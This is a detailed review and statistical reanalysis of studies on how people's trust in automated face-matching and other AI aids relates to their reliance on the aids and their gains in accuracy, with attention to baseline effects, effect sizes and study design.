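The ratings from 0 to 10 avoid the problem of unequal groups because they use everyone's degree of trust. For these analyses the researchers measured improvement differently, as a share of what was possible:

share of possible improvement = (aided accuracy − baseline accuracy) / baseline error rate.

A person who goes from 26 right out of 40 to 33 has removed 7 of 14 errors, or 50%. A person who goes from 36 to 38 has also removed 50%, despite a much smaller gain in percentage points. The measure is fairer to skilled people, who have few errors to remove, but a few extra errors can lower their scores sharply. Someone who drops from 38 to 36 scores −100%, and the lowest score in the experiment was −300%. Three people with perfect baselines had no score because the formula would divide by zero. The median score was 56%.

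Relative trust had a rank correlation of 0.32 with this share. A rank correlation uses only people's order on each measure, which keeps the extreme scores from dominating. The correlation was moderate, meaning that people with higher relative trust tended to improve more, with many exceptions.

Much of this relation comes from self-confidence. Rated trust in the system alone had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of possible improvement and 0.12 with the plain gain in percentage points, the latter not statistically significant. Relative trust had a correlation of 0.27 with the plain gain. People who rated the system highly also tended to rate themselves highly (a correlation of 0.29), but the two attitudes have opposite effects on whether people take the aid's advice when they disagree with it. Subtracting self-confidence from trust in the system separates people who trust the system more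 than themselves from people who simply give high ratings.

In this experiment, self-confidence had a correlation of only 0.09 with baseline accuracy. Confident participants therefore had little or no extra skill to justify overruling the aid or to make up for the benefit they lost by doing so.

The other questions gave similar results. The 25 people who thought they were better than the system achieved a median of 22% of their possible improvement, compared with 60% for those who thought the system was better. People who would prefer a human partner achieved 40%, compared with 58% for those who preferred the system. In both comparisons, the two groups were about equally accurate at baseline, so different starting points are a less likely explanation here than for the yes-or-no trust question.

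### The cost on the aid's errors

Trusting users gained more from the aid, but they also did worse when it was wrong. Carragher and colleagues could measure this because the aid was wrong on two pairs in each of the two sets. Each participant had judged two of these four pairs alone and saw the other two with the wrong answer displayed.

| Group | Correct out of 2, alone | Correct out of 2, with wrong advice |
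|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system (130 people) | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Did not trust it (30 people) | 1.57 | 1.33 |

Without advice, the groups did equally well on these pairs. Wrong advice lowered the accuracy of both, by about half a pair for trusting users and about a quarter of a pair for the others. The difference between the groups with wrong advice was only just statistically significant (p = .044). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they call the evidence preliminary.

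These figures allow rough estimates of the two switch rates in the gain formula. Trusting users appear to have accepted about 65% of the corrections the aid offered them and about 32% of its misleading answers. The other users appear to have accepted about 41% and 15%, respectively. These estimates come from group averages, and the rates for misleading answers are based on two pairs per person. The estimates fit the earlier prediction that trust raises both rates. They also suggest that neither group followed the aid blindly, since each accepted its correct answers far more often than its wrong ones.

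Compared with the others, trusting users corrected about two more pairs when the aid was right and got a quarter of a pair more wrong when it was wrong. At a real border, some errors might matter more than others, because accepting a wrong "same" lets an impostor through, while rejecting a correct one only delays a genuine traveller. Overall accuracy counts the two errors equally.

### People who matched or beat the aid

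Neither group's average reached the aid's 95%, but 74 of the 160 participants matched or beat it. Of these, 37 scored exactly 95%, 22 scored 97.5% and 15 got every pair right.

Only 8 of the 37 people who scored exactly 95% had simply copied the aid, which was right on 95% of the pairs. Another 8 corrected both of its mistakes but also overruled it twice when it was right. The remaining 21 must have corrected one mistake and overruled the aid once when it was right, since no other combination leaves two errors in 40 pairs. The 15 people with perfect scores overruled the aid on exactly the two pairs where it was wrong. With only two such pairs, it is hard to say how much of this was skill and how much was luck.

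The 74 people who equalled or beat the aid were already better at the task, with an average baseline accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for everyone else. Among the 74, those who beat the aid had similar baseline accuracy to those who only equalled it. The baseline averages were 85.1% for people who equalled the aid by finishing on 95%, 86.4% for those who finished on 97.5% and 86.2% for those who finished on 100%.

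Carragher and colleagues describe the best performers as people who are skilled at matching faces and trust automation. The evidence about trust is indirect, because it comes from correlations of aided accuracy with trust (0.25) and relative trust (0.29) across all 160 participants, not from comparing trust between the 74 and the rest. Their reasoning is still plausible. A skilled person who distrusts the system will overrule its correct answers, and a trusting person with little skill will miss its errors.

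### How the researchers interpret the results

All seven pre-registered predictions held. Carragher and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in automation benefit more from an accurate aid, and they suggest that employers could consider this when choosing staff to work with facial recognition. They also warn against judging such a system by how much its users improve. Most people could have improved by copying all of the aid's answers, but then they would have contributed nothing. In their view, a person and an algorithm should be more accurate together than either is alone, and the average participant did not meet this standard, whether or not they trusted the aid.

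It is unclear why people overruled an aid they knew was 95% accurate. After the baseline phase, participants estimated their own accuracy at 64% on average, far below their actual 82%, and the aid's at 88%. Someone who believed this and couldn't tell good advice from bad should have deferred every time. Yet 127 of the 160 participants predicted that they would score below 95% with the aid, and the average prediction was 81.5%. Carragher and colleagues think participants may have known that they would reject correct answers. Another possibility they raise is probability neglect, a tendency to ignore a stated probability when making a particular decision.

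The researchers state several limits. Their participants were members of the public working online for a small payment. Border staff who use such systems every day might trust them more, especially since trust rose slightly after use in this experiment, and some specialist face examiners are much better at the task. Another limit is that the researchers added errors to the aid's advice. Leading systems exceed 99.9% accuracy on standard tests with good photographs. However, those tests include many easy comparisons, while tests for people use deliberately difficult pairs. People and algorithms also tend to fail on the same pairs, which makes an algorithm's real errors hard for people to catch.

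The task was also easier than the researchers had intended. People in an earlier study had averaged 76.4% on the same test, about 6 points below the baseline here, so more participants may have matched the aid than would on harder pairs. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) also suspected that unaided scores on their first test, the short Glasgow test, were too high for the aid to make much difference, so they switched to harder faces. With those faces, and each pair visible for at most ten seconds, an aid that was 92.3% accurate raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was larger than in the trust experiment, but people remained much further below the aid than in that experiment.

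Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, removed the artificial errors by using a real system that was right on all 160 of their pairs. They told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but no participant reached 100% accuracy. In the one experiment that measured trust, with 56 people, trust had no detectable relation to participants' aided accuracy (correlation −0.08) or to the share of the possible improvement they achieved (−0.04). However, the ten trust questions were about using AI in general, and participants answered them after the task, whereas Carragher and colleagues had asked beforehand about the particular system people were about to use.

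## How a trust-by-phase interaction is tested, and what can mislead

In the pre-registered experiment, the evidence that trusting people gained more is a single interaction test from an analysis of variance, F(1, 158) = 5.53. With two groups and two phases, this test is equivalent to a t-test comparing the two groups' gains. That makes it possible to work out how large the difference was, how precisely the experiment measured it, and what besides trust could have produced it.

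### The interaction as a t-test

Each person has a baseline score B and an aided score A. The analysis of variance in effect replaces these with the person's average, (A + B) / 2, and their gain, A − B. The test of trust's overall effect compares the two groups' averages, and the test of the interaction compares their gains. The interaction test compares the difference in gains with how much gains vary within each group. A t-test on the gains does the same, so the interaction's F is the square of t.

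The size of the effect follows in four steps:

1. The square root of 5.53 is 2.35, which is t.
2. t is the difference in mean gain divided by its standard error. With groups of 130 and 30, the standard error is √(1/130 + 1/30) = 0.203 standard deviations of gain, so the difference is 2.35 × 0.203, or about 0.48 standard deviations (an effect size that psychologists write as d).
3. Carragher and colleagues report a standard deviation of 9.3 percentage points for gain, so the difference is about 4.4 points.
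4. The standard error is 0.203 × 9.3, or 1.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 8.1 points.

F, the group sizes and the standard deviation come from the paper, and the other numbers are calculated from them. The interval runs from less than one face pair to more than three, out of 40, so the experiment gives fair evidence about the direction of the effect but little about its size. A test that uses only the rank order of people's gains gave a similar p value (.027), so the result is probably not due to a few extreme scores.

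The uneven group sizes make the estimated difference considerably less precise. The table compares the actual split with an even one, assuming the same difference and the same spread of gains.

| | 130 and 30 people | 80 and 80 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% interval | 0.7 to 8.1 points | 1.5 to 7.3 points |
| Chance of detecting a true difference of 4.4 points | about 65% | about 85% |

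Because the groups were uneven, the 160 participants gave about as much statistical power as 98 people split equally. Carragher and colleagues had calculated that they needed only 54 participants, based on a larger effect, the difference in gain between people who preferred a computer partner and people who preferred a human one (d = 0.78). They recruited many more because they could not assign people to trust or distrust the aid. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.48, a replication would need about 140 people in equal groups, or about 230 if the split were as uneven as this one.

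The experiment also tested seven predictions, which raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction divides the usual .05 threshold by seven, giving .007. The interaction (p = .020) would not be significant at that threshold, but the correlation between relative trust and improvement (p < .001) would be.

### Different starting points

Because the two groups' overall averages were almost equal, the 4.4-point difference in gain means the trusting group started about 2.2 points behind and finished about 2.2 points ahead. The published figures imply a rise from roughly 82% to 92% for trusting users and from 84% to 89.5% for the others.

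A lower baseline score leaves more room to improve, and it can also produce a larger gain through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The score of a person whose true accuracy is 82% will vary by about 6 points from one set of 40 pairs to another through luck alone. Some people score low at baseline because they are unlucky, and they would have done better the next time anyway. Because gain is aided accuracy minus baseline accuracy, that improvement counts as gain. In this experiment, baseline accuracy had a correlation of −0.73 with gain.

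The usual remedy is to adjust for baseline by comparing the final scores of trusting people with those of other people who started with the same score. Published standard deviations and correlations are enough for an approximate answer. In these data, each extra point at baseline was associated with a score about 0.3 points higher with the aid. The trusting group started 2.2 points behind, so if trust made no difference, it should have finished about 0.6 points behind. It finished 2.2 points ahead, so the adjusted difference is about 2.8 points.

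On this estimate, the lower baseline explains about 1.6 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 2.8 points have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.4 and a p value of about .03. This smaller difference is still significant at the .05 level because people's aided scores vary less after adjusting for their baseline. Carragher and colleagues' data are public, so anyone can run the exact analysis.

The adjusted estimate of 2.8 is better than 4.4 if the groups differed at baseline by luck. If people who trust the aid really are worse at matching faces, the adjustment overcorrects. A truster and a doubter with the same baseline score would still differ in skill, because the truster would probably have needed more luck to reach that score.

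Luck looks more likely here. On the scale from 0 to 10, people with higher trust had very slightly better baseline scores (a correlation of 0.08), the opposite of the pattern in the yes-or-no groups. People who gave higher estimates of their own accuracy also tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.21). Participants answered the trust questions after the baseline phase, and this correlation is evidence against the possibility that a bad experience of working alone made them trust the aid more.

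### Ceilings and percentages

High scorers have little left to gain. Suppose an aid halves everyone's errors. A group that starts at 80% correct gains 10 percentage points, and a group that starts at 90% gains 5. Whether the aid helped one group more therefore depends on the scale, since there is an interaction in percentage points but none in the share of errors removed.

The trust result does not depend on scale in this way. The trusting group was less accurate than the others at baseline and more accurate with the aid, and any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower accuracy will show the same reversal. Trusting users made about 54% fewer errors with the aid, compared with about 34% fewer for the others. But the reversal depends on a baseline difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups really started level, the evidence would come entirely from the aided phase.

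The share of possible improvement, which Carragher and colleagues used for most of their other tests, also has problems, and they are worst for the most skilled people. The lowest score in the experiment was −300%. No one's accuracy fell by more than 12.5 points, or five pairs, so the person with that score must have gone from one error to four. Their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 90%, but their score lowers the average of all 157 people by about 2 percentage points.

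The same behaviour also earns different scores depending on how good a person already is at face matching. Someone who trusts a 95% accurate aid completely and copies its every answer scores 75% if their own accuracy starts at 80%, 50% if it starts at 90%, and −100% if it starts at 97.5%.

The researchers used rank-based tests, which limit the influence of extreme values but do not remove the dependence on skill. The share still had a correlation of −0.24 with baseline accuracy, but this is much weaker than the −0.73 for the plain gain, so using the share does reduce that dependence.

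### Modelling single answers

Averaging 40 answers into one score per phase discards information about which face pairs people got right. The alternative is to model each answer with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1 × phase + b2 × trust + b3 × (phase × trust) + person + face pair.

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The last two terms allow some people to be better than others and some pairs to be easier than others. The coefficient b3 is the interaction. Raising the constant e to the power b3 gives how many times larger the aid's effect on the odds is for trusting people.

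The estimated group averages give a rough estimate of the interaction. With the aid, trusting users' odds of a correct answer rose from about 4.5 to 11, a factor of 2.5. Other users' odds rose from about 5.3 to 8.5, a factor of 1.6. The ratio of these factors is about 1.5. A model fitted to the individual answers would give a somewhat different number because it would separate the pairs' difficulty from people's skill.

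*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used models of this kind, though not to test trust. In its last experiment, 86 people judged 120 pairs of faces under three conditions, one of them without advice. Showing the AI's answer beside the faces multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.87. Face pairs varied much more than people did (variances of 1.82 and 0.75 on the log-odds scale). An analysis of each person's average treats the faces as fixed, so it cannot show whether a result would hold for other faces.

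To test trust, the model also needs a term that lets the aid's effect vary from person to person. The published tables of Kokje and colleagues list only differences in people's general accuracy. Only 30 people in the trust experiment said they did not trust the aid. Without the extra term, a model would treat 40 aided answers from one of them as 40 nearly independent pieces of evidence about distrust, and the interval around b3 would be too narrow.

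Analyzing single answers also lets researchers include in the analysis whether the advice was right, so they can separate the errors that trust helps to correct from the errors it causes.

### Trust and self-confidence in one number

Relative trust is one rating minus another, so its correlation with gain may come from either rating or both. The table gives the published rank correlations and, in the last column, values derived from them.

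| Rating | Baseline accuracy | Gain | Aided accuracy | Aided accuracy, baseline held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Self-confidence | 0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Relative trust | −0.06 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

In the column for gain, self-confidence matters more than trust. The two ratings varied by similar amounts, so they contribute to the 0.27 roughly in proportion to 0.18 and 0.12, with about three fifths coming from self-confidence. A reader who saw only the 0.27 could easily conclude that trust in the machine strongly affects gain, but much of the pattern comes from people who doubt themselves gaining more.

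Subtraction also gives a point of self-confidence the same weight as a point of trust. A person who rates the aid 9 and themselves 7 gets the same relative trust as one who rates the aid 4 and themselves 2, although the second person thinks poorly of both.

Entering the trust and self-confidence ratings separately is safer than subtracting one from the other, because their weights are then estimated from the data. The published correlations imply standardised weights of about 0.19 for trust and −0.23 for self-confidence when both predict gain. These are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so subtraction suited this experiment quite well, but it might not suit another.

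Gain is also a difference score, which affects the result for the trust ratings in the opposite direction. People who rated the aid highly were slightly more accurate at baseline, so they had slightly less to gain. With baseline accuracy held constant, the correlation between trust and aided accuracy is 0.24, twice the correlation between trust and gain. In a sample of 160, correlations above about 0.16 are statistically significant. Adjusting for baseline therefore weakens the result for the yes-or-no question and strengthens the result for the ratings. Together, the two adjusted results are better evidence for the hypothesis than the unadjusted interaction alone.

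### People were not assigned to trust the aid

Even with these adjustments, the comparison is observational. Participants decided for themselves whether to trust the aid, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Someone in a hurry might say yes to the trust question, barely look at the faces and copy the aid. With an aid this accurate, that person would gain a lot, but haste would be the cause. Someone who takes pride in the task might do the reverse. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around the difference, but it wouldn't show that trust caused it.

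Asking about trust before the aided phase rules out the explanation that people trusted the aid because it had just helped them. Researchers can also measure other likely explanations, such as response time and general attitudes to technology, and include them in the model. A stronger remedy is to randomise something that should change trust. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues did this in *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming* by varying the accuracy they stated for the AI. But this tests the effect of the statement, which could change people's answers in ways other than through trust.

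### The aided phase always comes second

Everyone in the trust experiment worked alone first, so practice, boredom or tiredness could have changed accuracy between the phases. Among the 230 people in Carragher and Hancock's unaided control groups, average accuracy changed little, and none of the five changes was statistically significant.

Although average accuracy was stable, participants leaned towards answering "different" in the first half and did so less in the second, with or without an aid. In the control group of the first experiment, accuracy rose by between 2 and 3 points on matches and fell by about the same amount on mismatches. These changes cancelled out because the test had equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but they would not cancel out at a border where nearly every traveller is genuine.

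Practice or tiredness could explain the interaction if it affects trusting and distrusting people differently. The control groups' data can't be used to check this, because Carragher and Hancock did not ask those participants about trust beforehand. A study could test it by measuring everyone's trust, then giving the aid to a random half of them in the second phase. If trusting people improved more only when they had the aid, practice could not explain the difference. This would be a three-way interaction between trust, phase and aid, and detecting it would need a considerably larger sample.

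Varying the order is another remedy. Kokje and colleagues rotated their three conditions, so some people did the unaided block first and others did it later. This balances out practice, but people who have already used the aid may apply what they learned from it in the unaided block.

### Two answers to the same face pair

Measuring a gain between phases means comparing a person's answers to two different sets of faces. Hua and colleagues avoided this by asking for two answers to every pair. Their 129 participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered "same" or "different", and said whether they were guessing, fairly sure or certain. They then saw the aid's answer next to their own and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. With their 92.3% accurate aid, accuracy rose from 65.3% on the first answers to 78.9% on the final ones.

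The researchers predicted that people would gain more from the aid when they had less time to look. This is also an interaction with phase, but it involves viewing time instead of trust. Every participant completed all three conditions, so differences between people could not be mistaken for effects of time pressure. The table gives the results, including first-answer figures derived from the published averages.

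| Viewing time | First answer | Final answer | Gain | Share of the gap to the aid closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 49% |

The interaction was statistically significant (F(2, 256) = 5.07, p = .007), with a clear difference only between 2 and 10 seconds. That difference was 2.6 points, smaller than the 4.4-point difference for trust, but the evidence for it is stronger because each person was compared with themselves.

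Hua and colleagues interpret the result as greater reliance under time pressure. People changed more answers after 2 seconds than after 10 (17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%). But the researchers also point out that people made more errors after 2 seconds and so disagreed with the aid more often. The last column suggests that this explains nearly all of the interaction, since people closed about half the gap between their own accuracy and the aid's whatever the viewing time.

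By the same calculation, trusting users closed about 75% of the gap to their 95% accurate aid, and the others closed about 50%. Room to improve therefore explains much less of the trust interaction than of the time-pressure interaction, if the estimated baselines are about right.

The first version of the time-pressure experiment used the short Glasgow test. Its results pointed in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to high unaided scores. Unaided scores were also high in the second experiment of Hua's honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), in which 56 students took the same test with an equally accurate aid. The students were already right on 84.5% of first answers, less than 8 points below the aid, and time pressure again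 had no significant effect.

The explanation is plausible, and the predicted result appeared with harder faces. But one significant and one non-significant result do not prove that difficulty caused the difference. If the short Glasgow test hides differences in gain, the trust effect might be larger on harder faces, and Carragher and colleagues also wanted their experiment repeated on a harder task.

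### What the switches reveal

The main benefit of asking for two answers is that researchers can count how often people change their minds. In a two-phase experiment, they can only estimate switch rates from group averages, as with the earlier figures for trusting and distrusting users.

When the aid was right, Hua's participants changed their answer to match it on 30% of pairs where they had said they were guessing, 16% where they were fairly sure, and 6.7% where they were certain. These percentages include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the aid. Without those pairs, the switch rates are roughly 70% for guesses, roughly 45% for fairly sure answers, and just under 30% for certain answers.

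Across all levels of confidence, participants accepted about 49% of the aid's corrections and about 40% of its misleading answers, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since they were correct on 57% of guesses and only 74% of answers they felt certain about. They gained mostly because the aid was right much more often than they were.

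The participants in Kokje and colleagues' last experiment were much better at telling corrections from misleading answers. In one condition, they gave a first answer and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They switched in 43.6% of these disagreements. The published breakdown implies that they accepted about 59% of the corrections and only 16% of the misleading answers. They were also far better at the task to begin with. About 88% of their first answers were correct, and their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%.

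Neither set of results includes switch rates by level of trust. Adding a trust question at the start of this design would show directly whether trust raises acceptance of right answers, wrong answers or both. The trust experiment provides only rough estimates of these effects.

Asking for a first answer could also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because people who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it. In Hua's procedure, they also could not check the faces again after seeing the advice, as a passport officer could. The thesis compared 74 people who gave two answers with 74 drawn at random from the trust experiment, and found no detectable difference in how much the aid helped. When the advice was wrong, the two-answer group was right on 64.5% of pairs and the other group on 68.2%. This is reassuring, but the two groups came from separate rounds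 of data collection, and a difference of a few points could have gone undetected.

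## What other studies find about trust, reliance and benefit

Trust can increase what someone gains from an aid only if people who trust the aid more also rely on it more, and relying on it more makes them more accurate. In their 2024 experiment, Carragher and colleagues measured trust and gain, the two ends of this chain. Most other studies measure one link at a time, and the evidence linking trust to reliance is weaker than that experiment would suggest.

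### Do more trusting people rely more?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance. They call the average correlation across people "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In a 2023 dissertation, Patton reviewed 14 articles on the same question and found a weighted average correlation of .15, with individual results between −.23 and .71. At that average, differences in trust account for roughly 2% of the differences in reliance (.15² ≈ .02). This estimate may be slightly too high, because one article reported the size of its significant correlation but not of its non-significant one.

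A correlation of .15 would produce only a small trust-by-phase interaction. If people's switch rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an illustrative assumption), someone one standard deviation above the average in trust would switch 7.5 points more often than someone one standard deviation below it. With an aid 13 points more accurate than its users, the difference in gain would be about 1 point under the gain formula. The 2024 experiment found a difference of 4.4 points, or about 2.8 after adjusting for baseline. Reliably detecting a correlation of .15 requires about 350 people, far more than most of these studies had.

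The low average contrasts with the plant studies, in which trust and use of the automation were closely related. Patton's table includes correlations across people from two of those studies. In John Lee and Neville Moray's experiment with 18 operators, the three correlations between trust and use ranged from −.17 to −.23. Muir and Moray's two correlations, each from six people, were −.16 and .71. With so few operators, none of these figures is strong evidence by itself. But the close relation in Lee's time-series model was partly about change over time. An operator may use the automation more on days when their own trust is high, even if operators with high trust do not use it more than their colleagues do. The hypothesis about gain compares people with each other, so the low correlations are the relevant ones.

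Trust and reliance both increase when experimenters make the automation more reliable. In the studies that Patton and Wickens reviewed, however, trust ratings increased twice as fast as reliance.

Trust may be more closely related to how carefully people monitor the automation. In Patton's review, three correlations between trust and monitoring, inferred from eye movements, averaged −.31, so people with more trust tended to look less at what the automation was doing. The correlations came from samples of 35 and 6. If the pattern is real, trust could affect accuracy without changing how often people accept advice.

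### Pilots who used automation regardless of trust

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found the second link but not the first. Seventeen US Army aviators used a simulator in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to the automation, which was 70% or 90% reliable, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. They answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and one about this automation after each trial.

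Each additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher. But neither questionnaire predicted how long aviators left it on (all p values above .48), whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed the prompts. Their use of automation depended much more on the job. Across the 68 trials, aviators chose to automate resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, compared with about 25 times for each of the other two jobs. They also followed prompts more often when they rated their workload higher.

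With 17 people, a correlation across individuals has to exceed about .48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a correlation of .15 or even .3. Its evidence that workload and the type of job have large effects is stronger than its evidence that trust has none. The automation's reliability also had no detectable effect on the aviators' use of it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have regarded both versions as good enough.

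### A correlation with two signs

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a much stronger relation between trust and reliance, but their results contradict each other. In the study, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with the help of an AI system that predicted whether each claim was true or false and judged half of them correctly. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They used 73% of its correct predictions and 36% of its incorrect ones.

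Across all participants, trust correlated at .425 with use of the AI's predictions. Within the study's three groups, which each received a different kind of explanation, the reported correlations are −.35, −.17 and −.35. A correlation can be positive overall and negative in every group only if the groups differ substantially on both measures, for example if one group is high in both trust and use and another is low in both.

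These groups were nearly the same in average trust (33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and in average use of the predictions (52%, 58% and 54%). The test comparing the groups' trust also contains an error, since the reported p of .40 matches an F of .91, not the reported .091. If F is .91, a person's group accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust and less than 2% of the variation in use. Differences between groups could then shift the overall correlation by only about 0.01, so +.425 and the three negative figures cannot all describe the same two variables.

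The negative figures probably describe a different correlation. They average −.29, exactly the overall correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the *evidence* (the source documents participants could open beside each prediction). A labelling error would explain this, and the positive correlation would then stand. Such an error would also fit the rest of the paper, in which people who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

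Even if .425 is right, it is not directly comparable with Patton's .15. Participants rated their trust after the task, when they knew how often they had used the predictions. Four of the ten questions were also about whether they would depend on the system or act on its output, which is close to measuring reliance itself.

### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

Trust may also look weak because many studies leave out self-confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured both. In their first study, 200 people in the United States planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. Before each one, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. They could then press a button to see a plan written by GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of events.

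The odds of asking for the AI's plan rose about fivefold with each standard deviation of confidence in the AI, and fell to about a fifth with each standard deviation of self-confidence. The two ratings did not detectably interact (p = .524), so confidence in the AI mattered about as much whether or not people doubted themselves. These roughly equal and opposite effects support using relative trust. Because people rated one event at a time, the ratings could also pick up changes within a person that a single trust score would miss.

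Confidence had less effect once people had asked for the plan. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how similar each person's text was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity rose by 0.02 for each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. Most people who asked for the plan stayed close to it, and over half of their answers were more than 80% similar.

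Their second study comes close to testing the trust-by-phase interaction. They randomly assigned 300 people either to receive the AI's plan for two of the events or to work without it. Plans written with advice contained 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. This benefit did not detectably depend on people's earlier confidence in the AI (interaction p = .241).

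The researchers had also deleted three important steps from the AI's plans. People who saw the plans included 18% of these steps, compared with 25% for people working alone, and confidence in the AI again made no detectable difference. The type of task may explain why confidence had no detectable effect. A face-matching participant who disagrees with the aid has to choose one answer, while someone planning a camping trip can paste in the AI's list and keep their own ideas as well. People with little confidence in the AI could therefore benefit from it without choosing its answer over their own.

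*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an older and much larger experiment, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right half the time, so with only two possible answers it differed from respondents' first answers about half the time, however skilled they were. Respondents changed 23% of all their answers, which means they switched in roughly 46% of the cases where the advice differed from their first answer.

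Less confident respondents switched their answers more often, as expected, though Horowitz and Kahn inferred confidence from scores in five practice rounds with feedback. After AI advice, respondents who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

The result for trust is harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn write that people with more trust in AI switched more, although not in a straight line, and their graph of average switching supports this. But in their regressions the coefficients for "AI sentiment" are negative, and the largest (−0.349) is statistically significant. The scale may have been reversed in the regressions, or the relation may change direction once the model accounts for people's knowledge and experience of AI, which were correlated with trust. Although the study is large, it is therefore uncertain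 evidence about the direction of the first link.

The same study also found that respondents with above-average trust switched considerably more when they read that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" than when they read that its testing was still under way. The description made little difference for respondents with below-average trust.

### Guidance that is right half the time

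*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that seems to contradict the 2024 experiment most directly. In the study, 295 online participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or computer-generated. Half were real. Each face came with a written prediction, and some participants read that the predictions came from an AI, while others read that they came from people. The researchers had written all of the predictions, and exactly half were wrong. Participants knew only that the guidance might be useful.

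Pearson and colleagues had no baseline phase, so they compared their participants with an earlier sample who had judged such faces without guidance and were right 67% of the time. Putting that figure into the gain formula gives rough switch rates for the AI group.

| | Guidance right (40 faces) | Guidance wrong (40 faces) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers expected without guidance | 26.8 | 26.8 |
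| Correct answers with AI guidance | 30.5 | 22.1 |
| Change | +3.7 | −4.7 |
| Estimated switch rate | 28% | 18% |

On net, participants made one more error in 80 faces, a loss of about 1 percentage point. They seem to have accepted a larger share of the corrections than of the misleading answers, but they saw twice as many misleading answers. Someone who is right 67% of the time would be wrong on about 13 of the 40 faces with correct predictions and right on about 27 of the 40 with incorrect ones. To break even, they would have to accept corrections at twice the rate of misleading answers.

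Pearson and colleagues think participants may have used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and only 17.9 of the 40 incorrect ones. But a person who never read the cards and was right 67% of the time would show the same pattern. They would agree with 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the incorrect ones, because their own answers are usually right. That difference of 13.6 is slightly larger than the 12.6 in the experiment.

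The estimated switch rates also depend heavily on the baseline. In the earlier research, people judged the particular faces used in the experiment with an average accuracy of about 72%. If that is the better baseline, the guidance lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and people accepted 15% of the corrections and 23% of the mistakes. The true baseline could lie between the two figures, since faces chosen for their earlier scores may be somewhat harder the next time. An unaided group in the experiment would have measured it directly.

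People's self-reported reliance fits the formula better. The guidance was no better than chance, and people who said they used it more were less accurate: those who said they never used it were right on 70% of faces, those who sometimes did on 67%, and those who always did on 62%.

### Attitudes to AI and poorer judgement

After the task, participants completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. One part contains negative statements, such as that AI is sinister, and the researchers reversed its scores so that higher numbers meant a more favourable view. They then tested whether these scores predicted d′, a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell them apart at all, and the average in the AI group was 0.87.

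For each additional point on the five-point attitude scale, d′ was 0.15 lower across all participants (p = .004) and 0.19 lower among those with AI guidance (p = .008), which corresponds to a drop in accuracy of roughly 3 percentage points in the AI-guidance group. The relation was not significant among people with human guidance, but Pearson and colleagues do not report testing whether it differed between the two groups. Scores on the positively worded part of the questionnaire did not predict d′.

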